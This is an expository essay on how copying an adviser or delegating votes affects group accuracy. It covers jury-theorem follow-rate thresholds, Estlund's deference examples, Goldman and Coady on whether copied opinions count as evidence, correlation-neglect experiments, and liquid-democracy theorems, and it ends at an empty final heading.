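The better leader helps a group of 11 much more than the weaker leader does, but also does much more harm to a group of 399. The larger group would do best with no leader, and the weaker leader does less damage only because fewer people follow. Cato and Inoue call the weaker leader bad, although a leader with an accuracy of 0.6 is still more accurate than the voters.

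If two leaders both have follow rates above the threshold, a large crowd is as accurate as its leader, so the more accurate leader is preferable. If both rates are below it, the crowd's accuracy approaches 1 with either leader as the crowd grows, but it rises faster with the one people follow less. With 101 voters, the crowd's accuracy is 0.84 under a leader with accuracy 0.7 and a follow rate of 0.07, and 0.83 under the leader with accuracy 0.6. With 1,001 voters, it is 0.93 under the more accurate leader and 0.97 under the other.

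The paradox arises because the voters try to be right individually. Cato and Inoue assume that each votes for the answer they believe is correct, without considering what the group would gain if they relied on their own judgment. Pivato cites a 1998 theorem by McLennan about voters who care only about the joint verdict. For these voters, the most accurate combination of voting strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter could improve the verdict by changing strategy alone. But universal copying is also an equilibrium, because when everyone else copies, no single vote can change the outcome.

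### When people differ in competence and follow rate

Real voters are not equally competent. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove a version of the threshold that allows for this, for any finite number of options, and for voters who may each approve several of them. Let *Δ* be the amount by which voters' average chance of privately approving the correct option exceeds their average chance of approving any wrong one. The group's accuracy then approaches 1, whatever the leader's competence, if

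$$f < \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 1}$$

With two options and one vote each, *Δ* is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier one. Some voters may be incompetent or even malicious, as long as the average is good enough.

The theorem also comes with a group size that guarantees a given accuracy. For *m* options and a target accuracy *P*, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\left(\Delta(1-f) - f\right)^2}\,\ln\frac{m-1}{1-P}$$

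With two options, an average competence of 0.6 and a follow rate of 0.1, this formula requires 720 people for an accuracy of 0.9. At a follow rate of 0.15, just under the threshold, it requires 11,513. Because the guarantee covers the worst possible leader, far fewer people may be enough in practice. With a leader whose competence is 0.8 and a follow rate of 0.1, 41 people reach an accuracy of 0.91.

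In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) lets the follow rate vary between people and shows that the same guarantee holds with the average rate in place of a common one. Karge then asks whether a group gains more from better judgment or from less copying. Suppose voters with a competence of 0.75 follow a leader 20 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, 60 percent of them are right. Raising their competence to 0.80 would increase this to 64 percent, and so would cutting the follow rate to about 15 percent. In Karge's model, cutting the follow rate further than that gives a better guarantee than raising competence to 0.80.

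The average follow rate is a safe guide only if copying is unrelated to competence. Suppose half the people in a large crowd have a competence of 0.8 and half 0.4, and the average follow rate is 0.2. If everyone copies at that rate, 48 percent are right when the adviser is wrong, and the crowd fails. If only the weaker half copy, at a rate of 0.4, 52 percent are right and the crowd succeeds. If only the stronger half copy, also at 0.4, 44 percent are right. Average competence and the average follow rate are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because different people copy the adviser.

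### Can people defer and still be independent?

The model assumes that people copy blindly. Estlund argues that if they choose well when to defer, they can become more competent without losing their independence from one another, so that the jury theorem still applies. He supports this with an example of an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time and two voters, A and B. These are the probabilities of its eight possible outcomes:

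| | Both voters right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Adviser wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each voter is right with probability 0.60, and both are right with probability 0.36. Because 0.36 is 0.60 × 0.60, their votes are independent in the sense the theorem requires. Each agrees with the adviser 60 percent of the time. Estlund compares them with two voters who ignore the adviser, have a competence of 0.55 and agree with the adviser 53 percent of the time. Deference appears to have raised competence from 0.55 to 0.60 while keeping the votes independent.

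The example is valid, but the two voters are independent overall because two strong dependencies cancel. When the adviser is right, each voter is right with probability 0.625, but this drops to 0.52 if the other voter is right, a correlation of −0.28. (Estlund's text gives these probabilities as 0.52 and 0.4, which do not match his table.) When the adviser is wrong, the voters are always right or wrong together, so the correlation is 1.

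In general, the covariance between two voters is

$$q\,c_R + (1-q)\,c_W + q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

where *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>W</sub> are the covariances when the adviser is right and wrong, and *a* and *b* are again a voter's chances of being right in the two situations. In Estlund's example, the three terms are −0.0525, 0.05 and 0.0025, which add up to exactly zero. With blind copying, the first two terms are zero and the third is *f*²*q*(1 − *q*), which is positive unless the adviser is always right or always wrong. This agrees with Estlund's own finding that blind partial deference violates independence.

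Estlund admits that it is hard to imagine a mechanism that would make dependencies offset each other in real voting. He therefore offers a second table, with the same competences, in which he says the voters are independent overall, when the adviser is right, and when the adviser is wrong. But they are not independent when the adviser is wrong. Each voter is then right with probability 0.5, so independence would require both to be right with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.2375, so they are still negatively correlated. The formula shows that some negative correlation is unavoidable if voters are independent overall but more often right when the adviser is. The third term is then positive, so another term must be negative to offset it.

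This matters because a large group cannot sustain negative correlation between all its members. Suppose every pair among four voters fits Estlund's first table. When the adviser is right, an average of 2.5 voters are right. The average number of pairs in which both voters are right is lowest if two voters are right half the time (one pair) and three are right the other half (three pairs), which gives an average of two pairs. But the table gives each of the six pairs a 0.325 chance that both voters are right, for an average of only 1.95 pairs. The pattern is therefore impossible for four or more people. By a similar calculation, the second table can't hold for more than 20 people.

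In a large crowd, people can be pairwise independent only if they are about as accurate when the adviser is wrong as when the adviser is right. This undermines Estlund's suggestion that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, with each faction deferring to its own leader, could count as at least 9,980 independent voters. They could count as independent only if they were no less accurate when their leaders were wrong.

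A crowd can benefit from well-chosen deference without full independence, but its members must be right more than half the time when the adviser is wrong. Suppose that voters who are right 60 percent of the time on their own have an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. They can partly sense when the adviser is unreliable, so they copy half of the adviser's right answers but only a tenth of the wrong ones. They are then right 80 percent of the time when the adviser is right and 54 percent of the time when the adviser is wrong. Individual accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, and a large crowd's accuracy still approaches 100 percent, although the members' errors are correlated. If the voters copied blindly, they would have to follow the adviser about 74 percent of the time to reach the same individual accuracy, and a large crowd would be right only 80 percent of the time.

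Estlund describes the skill of knowing when to disagree with an adviser as adding wisdom to the adviser's. His example is a reader who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times in ten and believes they know when the paper is wrong. If the paper is right 70 percent of the time and the reader chooses when to disagree no better than at random, the reader is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A reader who could tell when the paper was wrong would do better.

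### Several advisers

People can also limit the damage from one adviser's mistakes by following different advisers. Suppose the members of a large crowd are each right 60 percent of the time when they judge alone, and each follows an adviser half the time. The crowd is split evenly among several advisers, who are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another. Members who judge alone and are right make up 30 percent of the crowd. Followers make up half the crowd, so more than 40 percent of the advisers must be right for the majority to be right.

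With one adviser, the crowd's accuracy is 0.80. With two, it is 0.96, because only one of them has to be right. If they disagree, their followers' votes cancel out and the people who judge alone decide the result. With three advisers, accuracy falls to 0.90, since two of them must now be right. With seven, it is above 0.99. Spiekermann and Goodin also describe the two-leader case as an anomaly.

Two advisers who always take opposite sides are better still for this crowd, because their followers cancel each other out on every question. The crowd's accuracy then approaches 1, even though at least one adviser is right no more than half the time. Advisers who always agree are equivalent to a single adviser, which Karge and colleagues therefore treat as the worst case.

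In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann favor having many independent opinion leaders. If there are enough of them and their audiences are similar in size, they need not be competent. The errors of advisers who do no better than chance mostly cancel out, so the voters who judge alone decide the outcome. But the number of advisers is a poor predictor of accuracy when one of them has most of the followers. If one of the seven advisers in the example has half of the followers and the other six share the rest equally, the crowd's accuracy falls from above 0.99 to 0.93.

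## What a copied opinion is worth as evidence

A group's opinions can also be evidence for someone outside it, such as a patient who hears that ten doctors recommend the same treatment. If all ten are repeating what one specialist told them, the patient has to decide whether their agreement adds any evidence beyond the specialist's opinion.

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, that a copied opinion may add no evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who has already taken the guru's opinion into account should not become more confident on hearing that a follower shares it, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. A listener who gave weight to everyone who does better than chance would wrongly count every follower in full.

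The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Write *H* for the claim, *X* for the adviser's endorsing it and *Y* for a follower's endorsing it. The two endorsements together have the ratio

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

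The first factor on the right is the evidential weight of the adviser's word alone, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower repeats the adviser whether the adviser is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who repeats a random 40 percent of what the adviser says also adds nothing, because 0.4/0.4 is 1 as well. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds evidence only if they are more likely to accept the adviser's answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

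Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, and an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time says yes. The odds that yes is correct are then 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The table gives the odds after ten other people agree with the adviser, if each responds independently once the adviser has answered.

| The ten people who agree | Chance of agreeing if the adviser is right | Chance of agreeing if the adviser is wrong | Odds after all ten agree |
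|---|---|---|---|
| Copy blindly | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Copy half the time, otherwise judge alone with competence 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 15 to 1 |
| Check the answer before accepting it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 231 to 1 |
| Always judge alone with competence 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 231 to 1 |

The people who check accept 60% of the adviser's wrong answers but 90% of the right ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Ten acceptances multiply the odds by about 58, as much as agreement from ten people who never listened to the adviser. A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance, because checkers are four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Each rejection therefore divides the odds by four, which cancels the adviser's own word. If seven of the ten accept the answer and three reject it, the odds including the adviser's word are back to about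 even.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person may have reached it independently, as when two witnesses saw the same event. Or the second person may have listened to the first one's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found that those objections failed. Laypeople often can't tell whether either happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may assume experts' opinions are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that this is a poor default, because experts in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert.

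### Choosing whom to follow

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the principle that an opinion copied entirely from someone else adds no evidence, and argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain Coady's objection that people who repeat a weather forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on that forecaster, a stranger has more reason to believe the forecast.

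Suppose that half of all advisers are right 90 percent of the time and half are guessing, and that an onlooker can't tell which are which. An adviser's word alone then gives odds of 2.3 to 1 that the adviser is right. Suppose also that followers study an adviser's record before choosing to follow. They follow 80 percent of the good advisers they examine and 20 percent of the guessers, and then repeat everything their adviser says. One follower raises the odds to 4.6 to 1. Ten followers who examined the record independently raise them almost to 9 to 1, and no number of followers can raise them above that limit.

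The limit is 9 to 1 because the followers provide evidence only about the adviser, not about the particular question. Even an onlooker who is sure that the adviser is good must allow for the chance that a good adviser is wrong this time. Coady is therefore right that blind repetition can be informative when the followers did not choose their adviser blindly. Goldman's conclusion still holds if the onlooker already knows how reliable the adviser is. It also holds if the followers chose the adviser only because others had, since their choices are then weak evidence of the adviser's record.

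Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. She distinguishes followers who parrot a source from those who depend on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for signs of error and comparing what it says with what they already believe. An autonomous follower's belief can count as additional support even if it rests entirely on the source. Parrots add no support, but Lackey attributes this to their irrationality, which disqualifies them as the source's equals. She therefore sees no need for a principle about dependence.

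Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defends such a principle with a case in which nobody copies anybody. Dawn determines the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are 90 percent reliable, and everyone applies them without mistakes. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, even though everyone involved is rational and equally well informed. The millions count as one opinion because, after hearing the first of them, the onlooker could predict what the rest would say.

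Barnett therefore calls one opinion completely dependent on another if an onlooker who learns the second can predict the first with certainty. This definition fits much of what Lackey says. An onlooker who doesn't know whether a follower will find the source trustworthy learns something from the follower's agreement, but one who already knows that the follower trusts the source completely learns nothing more from it, although the trust itself was evidence. Unpredictable agreement isn't always evidence, however. Goldman's follower, who repeats a random 40 percent of the adviser's answers, is a counterexample. The likelihood ratio gives the right answer in both cases, provided it reflects what the onlooker knows about the follower.

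### Experiments on counting the same information twice

An onlooker who mistook the adviser and ten blind followers for eleven independent people, each right 80 percent of the time, would put the odds that they were right at about 4 million to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by asking people to estimate a number from four computers' noisy signals. One group saw all four signals. The other saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each averaging that signal with one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could recover each hidden signal by doubling a report and subtracting the first signal.

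Someone who averages the four figures in the second group gives the first computer five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Enke and Zimmermann scored each estimate from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for not correcting at all. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate signals. A score of 0.68 gives the first computer about half the weight. Tripling the payments hardly changed the result (0.65 against 0.02), and people did not improve over ten rounds.

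One round of a variant with slightly different rules shows how this misleads people. The true number was −23, and the signals were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. People who saw the signals separately gave a median estimate of 75. Those who saw the overlapping reports gave a median of 208.5, because the first signal was far too high.

When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of people, about 17 percent avoided the mistake almost entirely and the rest made little adjustment. In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero, so many people can make the correction when there is less to keep track of. The mistake may also matter in markets, even though informed traders might be expected to correct others' errors. In an experimental asset market, Enke and Zimmermann found that correlation neglect affected aggregate outcomes as well as individual beliefs.

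*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes later experiments in which small groups, like individuals, often treated correlated signals as independent. Accounting for this overlap is usually even harder outside the laboratory. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's study could work out exactly how the reports overlapped, but a patient rarely knows which doctors spoke to the same specialist.

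### When following is reasonable for each person

Blind following leaves onlookers with less evidence, but the followers themselves may have no reason to stop. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, imagines Ted, who believes whatever he reads in certain online sources and knows nothing about their credentials. The sources are reliable, and so are any others he might easily have used. Ted would learn that he should carry on as before if he investigated them carefully, and might switch to worse ones if he investigated them badly. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that blind reliance is not in itself a problem for someone who wants true beliefs, and that it is often easier to improve people's sources than their ability to judge them.

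The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that when I have good reason to think an authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons instead of being added to them. She calls this pre-emption, and adapts it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose I am right 60 percent of the time and the authority 80 percent, independently of each other. When we disagree, the authority is right 73 percent of the time, so overruling the authority will probably make my beliefs less accurate.

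Critics object that I sometimes need my own reasons to recognize an exception. Lackey argues that someone who has set those reasons aside has no basis for rejecting an authority's outrageous claim, and proposes treating experts as advisers whose word is evidence to be weighed. A patient may also know something that the doctor doesn't, such as an allergy that is missing from the records. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, allows for this even when I defer completely. He says I should believe what I expect the adviser would believe if they had my extra evidence.

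Pre-emption can be a bad policy for a group even if it is the best one for each person. The people in the table who check the adviser's answers accept 90 percent of the right ones and reject 40 percent of the wrong ones. Each is right 80 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), as often as a blind follower. Checking takes effort and doesn't make them more accurate, so someone who cares only about their own accuracy has no reason to do it.

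An onlooker can gain much more from followers who check the adviser's answer than from those who copy it blindly. With ten blind followers, the onlooker can do no better than the adviser's 80 percent. With ten checkers, an onlooker who accepts the adviser's answer when at least seven of them do, and otherwise rejects it, is right 91 percent of the time. A simple majority of the adviser and the ten checkers is right only 83 percent of the time, because most of the checkers usually accept the adviser's wrong answers too. In a very large crowd of checkers, about 90 percent would back a right answer and 60 percent a wrong one. The majority would then always side with the adviser, but an onlooker could tell from its size whether the adviser was wrong.

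Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks proved a more general result in *The Independence Thesis* (2011). In their model, scientists repeatedly choose among methods whose success rates they don't know, and learn from their own results and their colleagues'. The paper defines several standards of rationality for individuals and for groups, and shows that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. For example, a scientist who switches methods only when a colleague's does better would never change methods when working alone, but a group of such scientists who start with different methods might find the best one. The result means we can't assume a group is rational because each follower is, but the model has no votes or single adviser, so it doesn't show how much harm copying does.

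The same conflict arises among experts. Finnur Dellsén argues that agreement among experts is better evidence for laypeople when the experts form their opinions autonomously than when they defer to one another. Wright (2024) disputes this result but gives a different account of why independence between experts is valuable.

### Reporting one's own judgment separately

People could avoid much of this conflict by acting on the adviser's answer and recording what they thought before they heard it. Writers on deference at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, call this earlier judgment an "independent impression". They distinguish it from an all-things-considered belief, which also takes other people's opinions into account. For example, someone might say a project looks promising to them, but they expect it to fail because a better-informed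 colleague does.

Suppose that ten people, each right 60 percent of the time on their own, follow an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. If they report only their final beliefs, the group learns only the adviser's answer. If they also report their independent impressions, the group can overrule the adviser whenever at least seven of the ten impressions go against the adviser's answer. This rule makes the group right 83 percent of the time. With a hundred people and the best weighting, the figure is about 98 percent. Until the group pools the impressions, each person can keep following the adviser without losing accuracy.

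People have to write down their own judgments before they hear the adviser, because it is hard to reconstruct afterward what they would have thought. The main drawback is the work of forming a judgment they don't intend to use. Ten people must study the question to raise the group's accuracy by three points, and none of them benefits unless someone collects the judgments and acts on them. People also have little incentive to be careful when nothing they do depends on the answer, and they may be reluctant to record a view that an expert is about to contradict.

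A listener who mistakes an independent impression for advice and acts on it will be right 60 percent of the time instead of 80. Impressions formed without the adviser can still share errors if everyone read the same article first, and a hundred of them may then be only as informative as a much smaller number of independent ones. Independent guesses from people who know nothing about the question add only noise.

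## Why delegating to better-informed people can make a group less accurate

Under liquid democracy, people can hand over their vote instead of casting it themselves on an adviser's recommendation, and the person who receives it may pass it on. The hope is that people who haven't studied a question will leave it to someone who has, while anyone who wants to vote directly still can. In *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos trace the idea to 1960s proposals to let citizens either vote or name someone to vote for them. Bryan Ford described the modern version, in which votes can be passed along a chain, in 2002, and political parties such as the German Pirate Party have since used it.

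### How votes travel and add up

Each person chooses whether to vote or to delegate to one other person. A delegated vote moves along the chain of delegations until it reaches someone who votes. That person, the delegate, casts a ballot weighted by the number of votes they hold, including their own. The answer with more than half of the total weight wins.

Suppose that Ana delegates to Ben, Ben and Dev both delegate to Cara, and Gus delegates to Fay. Cara, Fay and Eli vote. Cara's ballot counts for four of the seven votes, Fay's for two and Eli's for one, so Cara decides the outcome alone. One of her four votes comes from Ana, who may never have heard of her. If Cara had delegated to Ana instead, the delegations would have formed a loop, and the votes of Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev would not have reached a ballot.

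*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) uses a model to test whether a group finds the right answer more often when people can delegate their votes than when everyone votes directly. In the model, people face a yes-or-no question, and each person has a level of competence and a set of acquaintances. They may delegate only to an "approved" acquaintance, meaning one whose competence exceeds their own by more than a set margin, *α*. Delegation can't go in circles, because each step leads to someone more competent. The people who end up voting are right or wrong independently of one another.

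Kahng and colleagues deliberately assumed that people delegate only to someone better informed. This favors liquid democracy, since real people sometimes trust the wrong person. If delegation can do harm even under this rule, poor judgment about whom to trust can't be the only reason.

### The star

In their simplest example, one person at the centre of a network has a competence of 4/5. Everyone else is on the rim, has a competence of 2/3 and knows only the centre. With a margin of 1/10, everyone on the rim approves of the centre. If they all delegate, the centre casts every vote.

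| People, including the centre | Group accuracy, direct voting | Group accuracy, everyone on the rim delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |

When everyone else in a group delegates to one person who is right 80 percent of the time, the group is also right 80 percent of the time. Each person who delegates replaces a vote that is right 67 percent of the time with a better one, yet delegation makes no difference to the accuracy of a group of three and lowers it in every larger group. As the group grows, the accuracy of direct voting approaches 100 percent, so the loss from delegating approaches 20 percentage points.

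The star is the case of one adviser whom everyone copies, except that the adviser now belongs to the group. A rule against delegating when a person has only one approved acquaintance might avoid the problem. Kahng and colleagues therefore asked whether any delegation rule could help in some networks without doing serious harm in others.

### Positive gain and do no harm

Let *M* be a rule that determines, possibly with some randomness, who delegates to whom. Let *G* be a network together with its members' competences. With *D* standing for direct voting, the gain from the rule is

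$$\text{gain}(M, G) = P_M(G) - P_D(G)$$

A rule has *positive gain* if, at every sufficiently large group size, there is at least one network in which it improves accuracy by some fixed amount:

$$\exists\, \gamma > 0,\ n_0 \quad \forall n \ge n_0 \quad \exists\, G_n : \ \text{gain}(M, G_n) \ge \gamma$$

A rule *does no harm* if its worst possible loss shrinks to zero as groups grow:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \quad \exists\, n_1 \quad \forall G_n \text{ with } n \ge n_1 : \ \text{gain}(M, G_n) \ge -\varepsilon$$

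The positive gain condition is easy to meet because one favorable network of each size is enough. The do-no-harm condition is much harder to meet because it covers every network, however contrived, although it allows losses in small groups. Direct voting meets the do-no-harm condition but has no positive gain.

Delegating to any approved acquaintance can make a group more accurate, although it does harm in the star network. Suppose a group has 21 pairs, each with one person who is right 70 percent of the time and one who is right 30 percent of the time and knows only their partner. If everyone votes directly, the strong and weak members cancel out and the group does no better than a coin toss. If the weak members delegate, the 21 strong members cast two votes each, and the group is right 97 percent of the time, provided their judgments are independent.

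### Why no local rule can have both properties

Under a *local* rule, a person's choice can depend only on whom they know and which of those acquaintances they approve of. Suppose Alice has a competence of 0.6, the margin is 0.15, and her four acquaintances have competences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. She approves of the last two but can't tell which is better. She might delegate to one of them at random, or delegate only if she has more unapproved acquaintances than approved ones. Both rules are local. A rule that sends her vote to someone who doesn't delegate further isn't local, because she would have to know what her acquaintances would do.

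Kahng and colleagues proved that, whatever the margin, no local rule can both have positive gain and do no harm. The pairs and the star show why. A weak member of a pair knows one person and approves of that person, and so does everyone on the rim of the star. A local rule that lets the weak members of the pairs delegate with some probability must therefore let everyone on the rim delegate with the same probability.

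This doesn't settle the matter, because a rule could have people delegate only rarely. Suppose each person on the rim has a competence of 2/3 and delegates with probability 0.1. When the centre is wrong, about 60 percent of them still cast correct votes, so the majority in a large star is still almost certain to be right. The threshold at this competence is a follow rate of 1/4, the same as for partial copying.

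To show that even cautious rules can fail, the proof adds outsiders who have no connection to the star and sets their competence so that the correct answer wins by only a small margin under direct voting. Suppose there are 10,000 people on the rim and 10,000 outsiders who are each right 36 percent of the time. Under direct voting, an average of about 10,267 of the 20,001 votes are right. This total typically varies by about 67, so the group is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If a tenth of the rim delegates, about 1,000 votes go to the centre. When the centre is wrong, the group loses about 667 votes that would have been right, and the correct total falls to about 9,600. The group is then right only when the centre is right, which is 80 percent of the time.

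A rule might also delegate only in particular circumstances, such as when a person approves of exactly three of their ten acquaintances. Any rule with positive gain must delegate in some circumstances, say when a person approves of *k* of their *m* acquaintances. The proof then builds a star with *k* equally competent centres. Everyone on the rim knows all the centres and *m* − *k* others on the rim, so they all face exactly the circumstances in which the rule delegates. If every centre is wrong, the group is wrong. With centres of competence *p*<sub>c</sub>, the loss therefore approaches at least

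$$(1 - p_c)^k$$

and does not shrink as the network grows. In the journal version, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) add that people gain nothing by learning which of their approved acquaintances is best, because the centres are all equally good.

The guaranteed loss can be small. With three centres who are each right 80 percent of the time, it is 0.008. The actual loss may be larger because two wrong centres out of three can be enough to lose a close vote. A rule that spreads votes over many centres is still much safer than one that sends them all to a single person, although both count as failures under the theorem.

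### Capping the number of votes a delegate can hold

Kahng and colleagues' solution is a central rule called Greedy Cap. It finds the person with the most approvers and gives that person the approvers' votes, up to a cap. It then removes everyone involved and repeats the process with those who remain. People who receive votes can't pass them on, and anyone whose vote isn't reassigned casts it directly.

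In the star of 101 people, a cap of five lets only four people on the rim delegate. The centre casts five votes, the other 96 people cast their own, and the group is still right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The cap works because it preserves the averaging that makes crowds accurate. If delegates err independently and their votes are about equally variable, the effective number of judges is

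$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of each delegate. When one person holds all *n* votes, this equals 1. When nobody may hold more than *C* votes, it is at least *n*/*C*, so it keeps growing with the group as long as the cap grows more slowly than the group does.

To prove that capped delegation does no harm, Kahng and colleagues consider how close the direct vote is likely to be. If the right answer has a large lead, the extra randomness from uneven weights is too small to overturn it. If the right answer is far behind, direct voting almost always fails, so delegation can hardly make the group less accurate. In a close vote, the effect depends on how many people delegate. If many do, each delegated vote becomes more likely to be right by at least the margin required for delegation, and the total improvement outweighs the extra randomness. If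 few do, the result hardly changes.

The theorem requires the cap to grow without limit as the group does, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. That square root rises only from 2.6 for a thousand people to 4.6 for a billion. The condition concerns the cap's rate of growth and doesn't set the cap for a particular group, but the proof covers only very light delegation.

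It also requires every competence to lie at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. Otherwise two people could decide the outcome of a vote of any size. Suppose the members who are always right outnumber those who are always wrong by one, and the two remaining members have competences of 1/3 and 2/3. Under direct voting, the group is right if at least one of these two is right, which has probability 7/9. If the weaker one delegates to the stronger, the group is right with probability 2/3. Delegation lowers the group's probability of being right by 1/9, even though nobody holds more than two votes.

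Greedy Cap works without information about anyone's exact competence, but it requires a complete list of who approves of whom and the power to refuse delegations. People on the rim of a star can't apply the cap themselves because they can't see how many others are delegating to the centre. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues object in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (2021) that this requires a central planner to monitor and control everyone's choices. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues propose a milder intervention in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018). People name several delegates they would accept, and a central system chooses among them to keep the largest weight as small as possible. The paper's model has no correct answer, so it measures how evenly votes are spread, not how often the group is right.

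### When delegating to less-informed people helps

Kahng and colleagues let people delegate their votes only to someone more competent. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, show that this restriction can make a group less accurate. In one example, one member of a group of five is always right, and the other four have competences of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The member at 0.6 may delegate to the one at 0.7 or to the first of the two at 0.5. The second member at 0.5 may delegate only to the one at 0.7.

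| Delegations | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| Second 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.790 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 and second 0.5, both to 0.7 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 to first 0.5 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 to first 0.5, and second 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.850 |

Every arrangement in which members delegate only to more competent members is less accurate than direct voting. The best arrangement overall sends a vote from the member at 0.6 to someone less competent. Two delegates then hold two votes each, and the member who is always right holds the fifth, so the group is wrong only if both delegates are wrong, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5. Sending the same vote to the member at 0.7 would give that person three of the five votes, and the other members could not outvote them when they were wrong.

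Concentrating votes can also help. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 201 are always wrong. The other 101 form a star, with one person at the centre who is right 98 percent of the time and 100 on the rim who are each right 99 percent of the time. Under direct voting, the right answer wins only if all 101 vote correctly, which happens 36 percent of the time. If everyone on the rim delegates to the centre, the group is right 98 percent of the time, even though the centre is slightly less accurate than they are. Delegation helps here because only the centre's error can then lose the vote, whereas an error by any of the 101 would lose it under direct voting.

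Average competence can also be misleading when people's errors share a cause. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study people who delegate before a public report appears. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Half the group is right 60 percent of the time either way. The other half is always right after an accurate report but right only 30 percent of the time after a misleading one, for an average of 65 percent. In a large group voting directly, 80 percent of votes are correct after an accurate report and 45 percent after a misleading one, so the majority is right only half the time. If each member of the second half delegates to a different member of the first, an average of 60 percent of votes are correct after either kind of report, and the group is almost certain to be right. Average individual accuracy falls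 from 62.5 to 60 percent, but a misleading report no longer makes many votes wrong at once.

### How far local rules can fall short

Caragiannis and Micha also compare local rules with two extremes, direct voting and giving all the available votes to one expert. Suppose that 100 people with a competence of 0.5 know only one expert, who has a competence of 0.6. Everyone else's votes are fixed, but the 100 can't see them. In one electorate, the right answer needs all 101 of these people's votes to win, and in another it needs only 40.

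| What the followers do | Accuracy if all 101 votes are needed | Accuracy if 40 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All vote directly | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Each delegates with probability 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| All delegate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The followers should all delegate in the first electorate and all vote directly in the second, but they have no way of knowing which one they are in. The theorem says that for any local rule, some network makes the group's accuracy fall short of the better extreme by almost 1/2 − *α*. With a small margin, that is nearly half. Some summaries describe the result as delegation doing much worse than either direct voting or a dictator, which suggests that it does worse than both at once. In the proof, the rule is far below the better of the two but about level with the other. (Delegation can do worse than both. In the group of five, one badly chosen delegation gives an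 accuracy of 0.675, compared with 0.795 under direct voting and 0.700 when the member at 0.7 controls the outcome.)

A central planner who knew the network and everyone's competence could avoid this mistake, but might not be able to find the best delegations. Caragiannis and Micha proved that getting within 1/16 of the highest possible accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the networks used in their proof, one person is always right and everyone else has a competence of 1/2. The group does best when the other votes are divided equally between two delegates. It is then right if either delegate is, which has a probability of 3/4. Any other division gives at most 11/16. Deciding whether the votes can reach two delegates in equal numbers is as hard as a standard problem in logic with no known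 efficient solution.

### Whether such networks matter in practice

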